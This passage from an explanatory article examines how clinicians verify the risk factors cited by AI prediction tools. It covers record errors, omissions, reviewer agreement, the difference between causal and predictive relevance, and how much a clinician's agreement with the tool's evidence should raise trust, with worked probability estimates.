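The notes and the coded tables can also disagree. Kwon and colleagues measured how often this happens in MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive-care records from one American hospital. Eight trained annotators, two to a note, picked out 8,042 items, such as drugs, measurements and symptoms, from 105 notes. They looked for support for each item in 14 tables of coded data, and consulted physicians on difficult cases. The tables did not support the note for 2,195 items, or 27%. The rate was 42% in discharge summaries and about 16% in physicians' and nurses'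 notes.

The 27% overstates how often the tables contradicted the notes, because the annotators used the same label when a table lacked the item. The study also doesn't establish whether the table or the note was wrong. When a prediction tool draws on several sources, a finding it cites can match one part of the record and conflict with another. The woman's medication list might still include oxybutynin, a bladder drug that can impair memory, although a note says she stopped taking it last spring. A program that reads coded data could cite the drug as a current risk factor, and a doctor who checked only the medication list would confirm it.

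AI scribes are a newer source of error. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, included 141 who were using this software. Of these, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, although about half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor. These figures cover only the errors that doctors noticed. The survey also found that 38% of users saw more errors when several patients or carers were in the room. People with memory problems often bring a relative, so their notes may be especially prone to mix-ups like the one about the husband.

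The opposite problem, a true finding that is missing from the record, is also common. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split 200 physician-written discharge summaries from MIMIC-III into 33,522 facts. A language model looked for each fact in the patient's earlier notes and found support for only 18.8%. The model had no laboratory tables or medication orders to search, and the researchers had shortened the longest records. But for the 114 hospital stays whose notes it could search in full, the figure was even lower, 14.3%.

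Dua and colleagues stress that an unsupported fact is not necessarily incorrect. Doctors put follow-up plans, their own conclusions and things they learned at the bedside into a discharge summary, and may not have written them down before. A prediction tool has only its inputs, so if it cites a finding that none of them contains, it has made an error even if the finding is true.

### Findings that the list leaves out

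Checking the factors a tool cites doesn't show what the tool left out. Suppose the woman's record contains a letter from a memory clinic, dated last month, with a score of 29 out of 30 on a cognitive test. The tool correctly cites her diabetes, her white-matter changes and her age. A doctor who verified all three would have no reason to open the letter, which is the best evidence against a high risk. Accuracy ratings such as those Liu and colleagues collected for Cerebra have the same limitation, because clinicians can rate only the evidence on the screen.

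In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and completeness of cited evidence separately. They gave 16 AI systems 750 cases from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Each case posed a question that an auditor might ask about a chart, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured in the 48 hours after a CT scan. The systems searched the record themselves and wrote a report with citations. For each type of question, clinicians had helped specify four to eleven findings that a sound answer had to address.

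GPT-5.5 rated 87% to 97% of the claims in reports from 16 systems as supported by the cited evidence, but the reports covered only 60% to 84% of the required findings. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 90% and 60%, so a reader who checked its citations would have found few problems in reports that omitted 40% of the required findings. The systems with the best-supported claims did not have the highest coverage, and the two measures had a slight negative correlation (−0.22). GPT-5.5 was also one of the systems tested, so small differences between systems may not mean much, but all 16 had higher support than coverage.

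One case involved a patient with liver disease, confusion and fluid in the abdomen. Infection of that fluid is a possible cause of the confusion, and clinicians check for it by testing a sample. The record contained no such test, so the correct answer was that the data were insufficient. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven of them reported that infection had been excluded. A reader who looked up only the findings these reports cited could have confirmed each one without noticing that nobody had done the test.

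AI-written summaries also leave out much of what doctors choose to include. Dua and colleagues studied doctors' discharge summaries containing 6,301 facts supported by the earlier notes. A general-purpose language model summarising the same notes omitted 4,210 of these facts (67%), and a medically trained one omitted 3,601 (57%). The researchers gave every fact equal weight, so many of the omissions may be harmless. But a list of eight cited factors is far shorter than a discharge summary and has to leave out more.

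*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, notes that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent, while other errors are visible on the page. To catch omissions from a list of cited factors, a clinician has to search the record for evidence against the prediction, which is much of the work the tool was supposed to save.

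### How well clinicians and software do the check

Chung and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in which clinicians did the checking themselves. They took two summaries of the hospital stay for each of 100 patients in MIMIC-III, one written by a doctor and one by a language model. They split the 200 summaries into 13,290 statements, some of them whole sentences and some single claims. Three clinicians from a group of 25 compared each statement with the patient's notes and labelled it supported, not supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or not addressed.

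The clinicians agreed most often on single claims from the AI-written summaries (88.5%) and least often on whole sentences from the doctors' summaries (66.6%). A sentence can contain several claims, and only some of them may be true. The doctors had also drawn on conversations and documents that were not in the database.

Agreement fell sharply for statements that might be wrong, to only 31% to 34% among the 3,402 statements that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported". Part of this drop comes from selecting statements in this way, because when one clinician out of three dissents, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, which gives 33%. But if the clinicians had usually recognised the same errors, many of these statements would have had three matching labels, and the average would have been much higher. Agreement was 66% to 89% for statements that at least one clinician had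 labelled "supported", even though they were selected in the same way. Clinicians can therefore agree that most of a summary is sound but disagree about which parts are not.

The software matched the final labels for 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of sentences from the AI-written summaries. Clinicians set the final labels by majority vote, and extra physicians settled three-way splits. Chung and colleagues suggest that the software exceeds the average clinician's ability, because clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of these claims and 84.7% of these sentences.

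That comparison favours the software. Two clinicians usually disagree when either of them makes a mistake, so each agrees with the other less often than with the correct answer. If there were only two labels, and each clinician chose the correct one with probability $p$, independently of the other, they would agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 84.7% then implies that each clinician is right about 92% of the time, and agreement of 88.5% implies about 94%. By this estimate, the software was about as accurate as one clinician on sentences and somewhat less accurate on single claims. The estimate is rough because there were three labels and clinicians can make the same mistake. The software used Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

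Comparing a note with coded tables is harder for software. Kwon and colleagues report agreement of 0.888 between their annotators, who had purpose-built search tools. Under lenient scoring, which accepted any clinically plausible answer, the best version of their software correctly classified 73% to 80% of the items the annotators had picked out, depending on the type of note, and about 72% of the items it picked out itself were correct. Under strict scoring, these figures fell to 65–73% and 63–66%, respectively. The software's most common error was classifying an item before gathering enough evidence.

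Dates and status caused much of the difficulty. The software had a step that screened out past events and future plans, which the tables for the current hospital stay would not normally include. When Kwon and colleagues removed that step, the share of the software's selected items that were correct fell from 72% to 63%. The overall score also fell when they removed the tools for searching by time and condition, but it rose slightly when they removed the tools for matching names to table entries.

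Programs can apply fixed rules to some of these checks. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that tests for negation, numerical agreement and consistent timing without using a language model. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, it had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. With fixed rules, a developer can trace why the program rejected a statement.

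The other clinician studies provide less evidence about human checking. Chatrath and colleagues had two clinicians independently judge the same 25 cases. They gave the same verdict on 80%, with a kappa of 0.69 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the clinicians worked from three AI-written reports and did not search the record themselves. If all three reports had missed a laboratory result, both clinicians would probably have missed it too, so the 80% mainly measures how similarly they interpreted the same evidence.

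Five clinicians checked decisions made by Dua and colleagues' software about whether a patient's notes supported a fact. They agreed with 19 of 20 decisions, but with so few, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. Each clinician reviewed a different patient, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed with one another. In a larger check of 797 facts, Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that did not see the original labels, agreed with 90% of the "supported" labels and 86% of the "not supported" ones.

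*Evidence-Grounded Mapping of Multimodal Human Sensing to Psychological Transdiagnostic Dimensions* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could score psychiatric symptoms from phone data, wearable sensors and questionnaires rather than hospital records. Another language model judged whether the evidence made each score reasonable, and three licensed clinicians reviewed a sample of 300 evaluations. The paper gives no results for this review, so it shows that researchers can set up such a check but not how well clinicians perform it.

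The scoring rules in that study did guard against treating missing data as reassuring, a mistake seen in one of the reports in Kamalov's study. A score of 1 meant that the person did not have the symptom at all. If a model gave that score without any relevant evidence, Hu and colleagues counted it as an abstention.

All the studies of hospital records described here used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, which contain mostly inpatient data from the same hospital. A dementia tool may read many years of outpatient notes by dozens of writers. Outdated problem lists and pasted paragraphs have had longer to accumulate in those records, so both clinicians and software may be worse at checking cited factors against them.

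### Errors that reviewers miss

The clinicians in these studies knew they were judging whether statements had support. Clinicians seem to catch far fewer errors when they read AI-written text while solving a medical problem. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians worked through simulated encounters using medical information from GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of its hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). About 13% of the clinicians detected none, and detection did not improve when the stakes were higher.

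NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes another trial, in which researchers planted the errors deliberately. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing clinically significant errors. According to Ashoo, accuracy was 76% in the group exposed to errors and 90% in the other. If the errors affected only the physicians who consulted ChatGPT, their accuracy would have fallen by about 20 percentage points.

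That trial scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning and did not count the errors they spotted. A physician could have noticed an error and still reasoned badly, or missed one that made no difference. Neither experiment directly tested whether people can check a cited factor against a patient's record. The errors were in medical information and advice, and participants had no patient chart of several hundred pages to compare them with. A chart would make some errors easier to prove, but searching it would take more time.

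Clinicians reviewing draft notes do much better. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One reason may be that the reviewer of a dictated note often remembers the patient or has a recording, whereas a doctor checking a cited factor in a 2017 note by someone they have never met has only the text. Review habits also vary. In the survey of UK general practitioners, 41% of the users said they corrected nearly all the notes their software produced, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

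### The work of checking eight factors

Suppose that a tool cites eight factors for each patient, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a patient's list contains at least one error is

$$1-0.95^8\approx 0.34$$

Even though 95% of the factors are correct, about a third of patients have an error on their list. In the tests by Chatrath and colleagues, the cited evidence did not support 3% to 13% of claims. At those rates, 22% to 67% of lists would contain an unsupported factor. Most of the unsupported claims were impossible to verify, but the evidence did not contradict them.

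If exactly one of the eight factors is wrong, a doctor who checks three at random has a 37.5% chance of picking it. In the study by Chung and colleagues, clinicians spent 1,618 hours assigning three labels to each of 13,290 statements, or about 2.4 minutes per label, which can serve as an estimate of the time each check takes. A quotation beside each factor, or a link to its place in the record, should make the check faster.

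| Factors checked | Chance of finding a single error | Chance that an unchecked factor is wrong, if those checked are all correct | Time at 2.4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 34% | 0 minutes |
| 1 | 12.5% | 30% | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 37.5% | 23% | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 62.5% | 14% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 19 minutes |

A doctor needs most of a ten-minute appointment to check three of the eight factors. If all three are correct, the chance that the list contains an error falls only from 34% to 23%. Checking all eight would take about as long as two appointments.

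The table also assumes that the doctor recognises every error they look at. If they recognise 80%, checking three factors finds a single error 30% of the time. At the 15.8% detection rate in the study that Ashoo describes, a doctor who checked all eight factors would find the error less often than one who checked three and recognised every error.

Errors may not be independent either. One misread note could produce three false factors about the same patient. At the same overall error rate, fewer patients would then have errors, but three random checks of that patient's factors would find at least one of the false ones 82% of the time. Doctors will probably look up what surprises them rather than choose at random, so the woman's doctor, who already suspected a memory problem, might never have checked "memory complaint".

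Software could check the factors first. Suppose a checker correctly classifies 90% of true factors and 90% of false ones, roughly the agreement that Chung and colleagues and Dua and colleagues found for AI-written text. With a 5% error rate, the average list has 7.6 correct factors and 0.4 wrong ones. The checker would flag 0.76 of the correct factors and 0.36 of the wrong ones, so about two in three flags would be false alarms. But the doctor would have only about 1.1 factors to look up per patient, which would take less than three minutes. If a list had one wrong factor, the checker would flag it for the doctor 90% of the time.

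This is a much better use of the doctor's time than checking three factors at random, if the doctor keeps taking the flags seriously even though most are false. The checker would still miss omitted findings and errors copied from note to note. The assumption that it catches 90% of false factors is the least certain part of the calculation. Developers need clinicians to label the errors they test the checker on, and the clinicians in the study by Chung and colleagues seldom agreed on which statements were unsupported.

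## How clinicians judge whether a cited factor is relevant

Suppose the 76-year-old woman's doctor has confirmed that every factor on the list is in her record. The doctor still has to decide which ones matter. A factor can predict an outcome without causing it, and even one that predicts and causes the outcome may not help anyone decide what to do next.

### Predicting, causing and deciding

A factor is statistically predictive if patients who have it get the outcome more often, or less often, than otherwise similar patients who don't. Let $X$ be 1 for patients with the factor and 0 for the rest, let $Y$ be 1 for patients who get the outcome, and let $Z$ stand for everything else the tool knows about them. Then the factor is predictive if

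$$P(Y=1\mid X=1,Z)\neq P(Y=1\mid X=0,Z)$$

A factor is causally involved if changing it would change the outcome. Statisticians write $do(X=1)$ for stepping in and giving someone the factor, as opposed to observing that they have it:

$$P(Y=1\mid do(X=1),Z)\neq P(Y=1\mid do(X=0),Z)$$

A factor is useful for a decision if learning about it could change what the doctor should do. Age strongly predicts dementia, but the doctor already knows the patient's age, so citing it doesn't help the doctor decide.

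A model trained on past records learns what predicts the outcome, which can differ sharply from what causes it. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of the project's systems learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. The project's doctors gave another reason, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*: people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner.

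In a hypothetical example, 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Patients with asthma have a 6% risk of dying if they are treated in intensive care and a 20% risk if they are sent home. Nearly all of them go to intensive care, so the model predicts a 6% risk. That prediction is good as long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients this way, but a hospital that sent them home because of it would raise their risk to 20%.

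Asthma is therefore relevant in all three senses, but the model uses it to move the estimate in the wrong direction for the decision. A doctor who sees "asthma" on a list of cited factors and agrees that it is relevant may not notice that it has lowered the estimate. Caruana's (2022) slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describe the unrepaired model as suitable for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under current care, while a doctor needs to know what would happen if the care changed.

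A referral to a memory clinic predicts a dementia diagnosis because a doctor already suspected dementia. The referral doesn't cause the disease, but it does lead to diagnoses being recorded, and a recorded diagnosis is what Cerebra predicts. The doctor who wrote the referral learns nothing from seeing it cited, but a locum who has never met the patient might discover that her appointment never took place, and could follow it up.

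Some of Cerebra's evidence may be circular in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that the prominent terms in that evidence during the last year before a diagnosis included "established dementia". A note that already describes the disease predicts the diagnosis very well but gives little early warning.

The absence of a test result can reflect a doctor's opinion of the patient. Caruana and colleagues trained a pneumonia model that assigned lower risk to patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. They suggest that doctors typically don't order the test for patients who look healthy.

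| Factor and predicted outcome | Predicts it? | Causes it? | Helps the doctor decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma; death from pneumonia | Yes, lower risk | Yes, but it raises the danger | Yes, as a reason to admit the patient |
| Memory-clinic referral; dementia diagnosis | Yes, higher risk | It leads to the diagnosis but not the disease | Only if the doctor didn't know about it |
| Blood urea nitrogen not recorded; death from pneumonia | Yes, lower risk | No | At most as a prompt to order the test |
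| Ingrown toenail in 2015; dementia diagnosis | Possibly, slightly | No | No |
| A bladder drug that can impair memory; dementia diagnosis | Possibly | It can cause symptoms that lead to one | Yes, because the doctor can stop the drug |

When clinicians rated the relevance of Cerebra's risk factors for Liu and colleagues, the "highly relevant" rate was 67.7%, but that rating does not show which of these meanings a clinician had in mind.

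### What clinicians say when asked

Clinicians readily notice factors that seem unrelated to the outcome. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians, 78% of them nurses, about a model that predicts death in hospital from intensive-care admission notes. One type of explanation highlighted the words that received the most attention in the model, and 21 participants complained that these words, which included some like "of" and "with", had little relevance to the outcome. Another type used LIME, a method that alters or removes words and records how the prediction changes. Fourteen participants said its highlights matched their own thinking.

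Participants liked the short written reasons best. Fifteen ranked them first, and nobody rated them as unreasonable. GPT-4 wrote these reasons from the note and the predicted outcome, without access to the workings of the prediction model, so a plausible reason might not reflect how that model reached its prediction.

For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist about a prototype that predicts worsening heart failure from seven blood values. All 15 saw three explanations of the same prediction for the same patient. Twelve ranked a bar chart of Shapley values first, and ten said it agreed with their clinical reasoning. One cardiologist said the chart matched "what I would have guessed at first glance". But ten of the 15 criticised another explanation, a rule based on two blood values, as too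 simple or too obvious. The internist said, "I already knew that." These clinicians liked seeing the factors they expected, but they also wanted to learn something.

The third explanation, a table of changes that would lower the predicted risk, showed that a factor can predict risk well without being a good guide to treatment. One change was a lower level of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, but the internist objected that doctors can't influence this marker directly. Another was higher haemoglobin, and a cardiologist worried that this might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment.

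*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) measured whether explanations changed which factors clinicians considered important. In the study, 39 nurses and physicians reviewed five synthetic patients whom a model had rated at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, they ranked the five most important factors and could revise the ranking after each of three explanations. An attribution explanation scored individual values, a counterfactual explanation showed changes that would lower the risk, and a rule-based explanation listed conditions sufficient for the prediction.

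| Type of explanation | Increased trust in the model (−2 to +2) | Increased understanding of the model (−2 to +2) | Factors whose rank changed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rule-based | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

All the ratings were mildly positive, and attribution did best on every measure. But on average, an explanation changed the rank of only 0.68 factors. The clinicians may have already picked most of the factors that the model used, or they may have been reluctant to revise their first answer. The design also encouraged agreement, because the model used 55 features but the patient table that clinicians worked from showed only 13, all of which appeared in at least one of the study's explanations.

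### Why approval can be high and agreement low

The highest approval came from a survey in *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification* (Cheong, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Nine laboratory staff viewed 18 images of white blood cells, each with a computer's classification and an explanation, and said whether the explanation matched their own reasoning. They agreed in 96.9% of the 162 answers, counting "somewhat agree", and agreed outright in 78.4%. Three of the five negative answers concerned a single image, for which the staff disputed the type of cell rather than the relevance of the features.

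By contrast, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) found in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* that clinicians seldom agreed with one another. Ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, judged predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. They worked in five pairs, each with an emergency specialist and an infectious-disease specialist, and both members of a pair saw the same ten patients. They rated on a six-point scale whether each of three types of explanation was easy to understand and whether it helped them make a proper decision. No pair reached a weighted kappa of 0.4, the researchers' threshold for moderate agreement, for any type of explanation.

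Kappa corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if the raters gave their answers at random but kept their overall proportions of each answer. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close, so ratings of 5 and 6 count as less disagreement than ratings of 1 and 6.

When nearly every answer is positive, raters will agree often by chance, and kappa can be low even though they rarely disagree. The blood-cell survey is an extreme case. Cheong and colleagues don't report a kappa, but their figures are detailed enough to calculate one, using a version for more than two raters called Fleiss's kappa. Any two members of staff gave the same verdict, positive or negative, on 94.75% of images on average. By chance, they would have done so on 94.02%. This gives

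$$\kappa=\frac{0.9475-0.9402}{1-0.9402}\approx 0.12$$

The survey had 96.9% approval but a kappa far below 0.4. The staff rejected so few explanations that the survey can't show whether they would recognise the same bad ones, so the low kappa isn't evidence that they held conflicting views. Researchers could test this by adding irrelevant factors to the real ones and counting how often each clinician rejects them.

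The low kappas in Pavia may have other causes. If one doctor rates every explanation a point lower than a colleague does, they rank the explanations the same way, but the difference still lowers kappa. Preferences also differed by specialty. Infectious-disease specialists preferred the Shapley chart in 72% of cases, while emergency specialists preferred it in 44% and a decision tree in 36%. One emergency specialist liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Each kappa is also imprecise because there were only ten patients per pair.

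The same ten clinicians agreed with 86% of the tool's predictions, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Accepting a prediction is a different judgement from rating its explanation. Two doctors can both accept that a patient needs a hospital bed, even if one finds the explanation useful and the other ignores it.

Clinicians can also agree closely with one another while rating explanations poorly. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026), three physicians rated explanations of 50 predictions of death in intensive care. Their average rating for "evidence linkage", the extent to which an explanation refers to specific findings about the patient, was 2.47 out of 5, below the midpoint of 3. The ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.911, which means that most of the variation came from differences between the explanations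 rather than between the physicians.

The explanations had obvious faults. Almost all listed sodium as increasing the patient's risk, whatever the sodium level, and some described a normal temperature as a fever. The physicians also knew what had happened to each patient and whether the model had been right, which may also have lowered their ratings. The study is better evidence that physicians can recognise bad explanations than that AI explanations are generally bad.

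Agreement was lower where the explanations varied less. Conciseness ratings clustered near the midpoint, and all three physicians were within one point of each other in 94% of cases, but Fleiss's kappa was only 0.29. One physician never gave more than 2 out of 5 for clinical specificity, which reduced the intraclass correlation to 0.443, although the other two agreed fairly well.

Yu and colleagues also tested an automated score of explanation quality, and it did not match the physicians' judgement. Among the groups of explanations the researchers had selected, the group with the highest average score was the one the physicians found least useful. Explanations scored higher for mentioning the patient's data, even if their claims about it were clinically wrong.

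### Whether an unfamiliar factor should count against the tool

These studies offer little evidence about how clinicians treat a factor they don't recognise. The blood cell explanations could include only features such as size, shape and colour, which laboratory staff already use. Haas and colleagues had two cardiologists check their explanations for plausibility before the interviews, and Hou and Wang screened theirs for obviously irrelevant content.

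The asthma rule is the best argument for suspicion. It was noticed because it contradicted what doctors knew, and if they had assumed the model was right, hospitals might have sent vulnerable patients home. The discovery also made the project team ask what else its models had learned. The team rejected its neural networks for this reason, although on one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for a simpler model. The concern proved justified when Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on data from 14,199 patients. They found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably because these patients too received earlier or more intensive care.

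But the asthma rule described a true pattern, and the doctors worked out the reason only because they took the rule seriously. Doctors could learn nothing new from a tool that cited only what they expected, which was the internist's complaint about the two-value rule. A familiar factor can also affect a prediction in unexpected ways. Age is a well-known risk factor for death from pneumonia, but in the same readable model the risk jumped at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and its effects on activity, insurance and access to care. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of the model. A doctor who saw only "age 86" on a dashboard would have no reason to investigate the jump.

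How much a surprise should count depends on how often true factors surprise the doctor. Suppose 5% of cited factors are false of the patient, and a doctor is surprised by 60% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. The chance that a surprising factor is false is then

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.60}{0.05\times 0.60+0.95\times 0.10}=0.24$$

That is nearly five times the usual rate, so the factor is worth looking up. But about three in four surprising factors would still be true, so the doctor shouldn't reject one without checking. For a doctor who knows less about dementia and is surprised by 30% of the true factors, the chance that a surprising factor is false falls to just under 10%.

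If the factor matches the record, the doctor can ask whether acting on the estimate would remove the reason the factor predicts the outcome. Sending an asthma patient home would remove the intensive care that made the risk low, so the estimate is unsafe for that decision. But if the toenail is only a sign of frequent doctor visits, giving the woman a memory test won't make the estimate wrong, and her doctor can ignore the toenail and still use the estimate.

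## Whether agreement with one's own interpretation is a reason to trust the tool

The 76-year-old woman's doctor already suspected a memory problem, so seeing "memory complaint" on the screen feels like confirmation. Whether it should count as confirmation depends mostly on how often the tool cites equally convincing evidence for wrong predictions.

### Agreeing with the conclusion and agreeing with the evidence

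A doctor can agree with a tool's conclusion, here a high risk of dementia, without agreeing with the evidence it cites. One colleague might also put the woman's risk at about 60% because she repeated questions, but consider her diabetes irrelevant. Another might accept every factor on the list and still think 62% is far too high.

Agreement on the conclusion can be high by chance when nearly every answer is the same, as in the blood-cell survey. If a doctor and a tool each picked one patient in 20 at random as likely to develop dementia, they would still agree about roughly 90% of patients. They are less likely to cite the same evidence by chance, because a record contains thousands of possible findings. But a list of age, diabetes and high blood pressure would match what many doctors expect for almost any patient in their late seventies.

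In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of agreement. Their tool distinguishes melanoma from nevi (harmless moles) in magnified photographs of skin. It looks for features on a fixed list, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. The features on the screen therefore determine the diagnosis, which is not guaranteed with Cerebra's display.

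The study had 116 clinicians and three phases. Clinicians first diagnosed images alone and chose their reasons from the same list of features. In the second phase they saw the tool's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its features. This gave the researchers a record of each clinician's own reasons from before the tool could influence them. They measured the overlap between a clinician's reasons and the tool's as

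$$\text{overlap}=\frac{2c}{a+b}$$

where $a$ is the number of features the clinician chose, $b$ is the number the tool found, and $c$ is the number in common. If a clinician chose two features and the tool found three, with one in common, the overlap would be 0.4.

Clinicians rated their trust in each diagnosis from 1 to 10. The average was 7.55 when they agreed with the tool's diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. To isolate the effect of the evidence, Chanda and colleagues looked only at the 871 images where clinician and tool gave the same diagnosis. The correlation between trust and the overlap of the clinician's reasons with the tool's was 0.087, so overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how the trust ratings ranked.

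This small correlation in the third phase probably did come from seeing the tool's features. Obvious melanomas could also have produced it, because everyone would notice the same features in them and trust the diagnosis. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis with the trust ratings from the second phase, when clinicians had not yet seen the tool's features. If obvious cases had produced the correlation, it should have appeared there too, but it was −0.05, with a margin of error that included zero.

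The correlation also differed between the two diagnoses. It averaged 0.087, but was 0.23 for melanoma and −0.1 for nevi. Chanda and colleagues suspect that a quirk of the training data caused the difference. One of the dermatologists who labelled the images had explained most of the nevi as "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. The tool learned to give the same explanation, which many participants didn't accept as a reason.

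These results suggest that clinicians' trust depended much more on the diagnosis than on the reasons, but they may overstate the difference. Clinicians rated their trust after seeing the tool's diagnosis, so some may have disagreed with the diagnosis because they distrusted the tool, rather than the other way round. The correlation between trust and overlap may also be too low, because overlap was close to zero for about half of the images, which left little variation, and because some clinicians probably give higher trust ratings than others whatever they see.

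Adding explanations raised trust by an average of 17.5% and clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Their accuracy rose from 72.3% to 73.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The argument for trusting evidence one agrees with

A match between the tool's evidence and a clinician's own reading of the patient should raise the clinician's trust in the prediction. The clinician's reading carries information about what is wrong, and the tool arrives at its evidence independently of that reading, so a match is like two witnesses giving the same account without having spoken to each other. The tool's evidence also matches the clinician's more often when its prediction is right.

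Clinicians' readings carry information, though perhaps less than one would hope. In the melanoma study, clinicians working alone had a balanced accuracy of 66.2%, where guessing would score 50%. Their reasons varied even more than their diagnoses. The reasons two clinicians gave for the same image had an average overlap of only 0.28, almost the same as the 0.27 between clinicians and the tool. A tool could therefore match one dermatologist's reasons for a diagnosis but not a colleague's.

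It is harder to defend the assumption that the tool's reasoning is independent of the clinician's. Fourteen dermatologists labelled the images that the melanoma tool learned from, and its training rewarded it for attending to the regions they had marked. Another dermatologist who agrees with its reasons is therefore partly agreeing with those 14 colleagues. Biopsies had confirmed the diagnoses in that training data, but *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) examines a tool that had no such external check. It learned to recommend one of four treatments from the choices that the clinic's own psychologists had made for 1,068 patients. If those psychologists tend to overlook a condition, the tool will probably overlook it too, and they will find its reasoning sensible.

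A tool that reads notes can depend more directly on a doctor's own judgement, by citing a suspicion that the doctor wrote down at an earlier visit.

Bayes' rule shows how much the remaining premise matters. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and its evidence aligns with the clinician's reading in 70% of its correct predictions. If $q$ is the share of its wrong predictions in which the evidence also aligns, then

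$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{aligned})=\frac{0.8\times 0.7}{0.8\times 0.7+0.2\times q}$$

| Share of wrong predictions with aligned evidence | Chance that the tool is right if the evidence aligns | Chance that it is right if the evidence doesn't align |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 60% |
| 60% | 82% | 75% |
| 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 78% | 86% |

If 60% of wrong predictions come with aligned evidence, alignment raises the doctor's confidence only from 80% to 82%. If 20% do, confidence rises to 93%. In the last row, alignment is a reason to trust the tool slightly less. This could happen if a language model wrote the reasons after seeing the prediction and did more to make the wrong predictions sound convincing.

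The doctor can't work out which row applies from an overall alignment rate, such as the 61.5% that Liu and colleagues report for Cerebra. They need separate alignment rates for right and wrong predictions.

The melanoma study allows a rough estimate of how much more likely a tool's conclusion is to be right when clinicians agree with it. Clinicians who saw only the tool's diagnoses, without explanations, agreed with 77.1% of them overall and 63% of the wrong ones. The tool had a balanced accuracy of 81%. If it was right about 81% of the images the clinicians saw, a diagnosis they agreed with had about an 84% chance of being right, three percentage points higher than the tool's diagnoses overall. Clinicians who also saw explanations agreed with 79.5% of all diagnoses and 67.9% of the wrong ones, which again gives a chance of about 84%.

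These clinicians had seen the tool's diagnosis before giving their own, and this weakens the signal. The same thing happens with evidence. Take the favourable row of the table, where evidence aligns in 70% of right predictions and 20% of wrong ones, and suppose that doctors now see the evidence before they have formed a view. In half the cases where they would have read the patient differently, they adopt the tool's reading. Alignment rises to 85% for right predictions and 60% for wrong ones, and the chance that an aligned prediction is right falls from 93% to

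$$\frac{0.8\times 0.85}{0.8\times 0.85+0.2\times 0.60}=0.85$$

The doctors now agree with the tool more often, but their agreement is less of a reason to trust it. They could not tell this from the experience, because an interpretation they have just taken from the screen can feel like their own. Experiments that vary the order of presentation can measure how often this happens.

### Advice that matches an expert's first judgement

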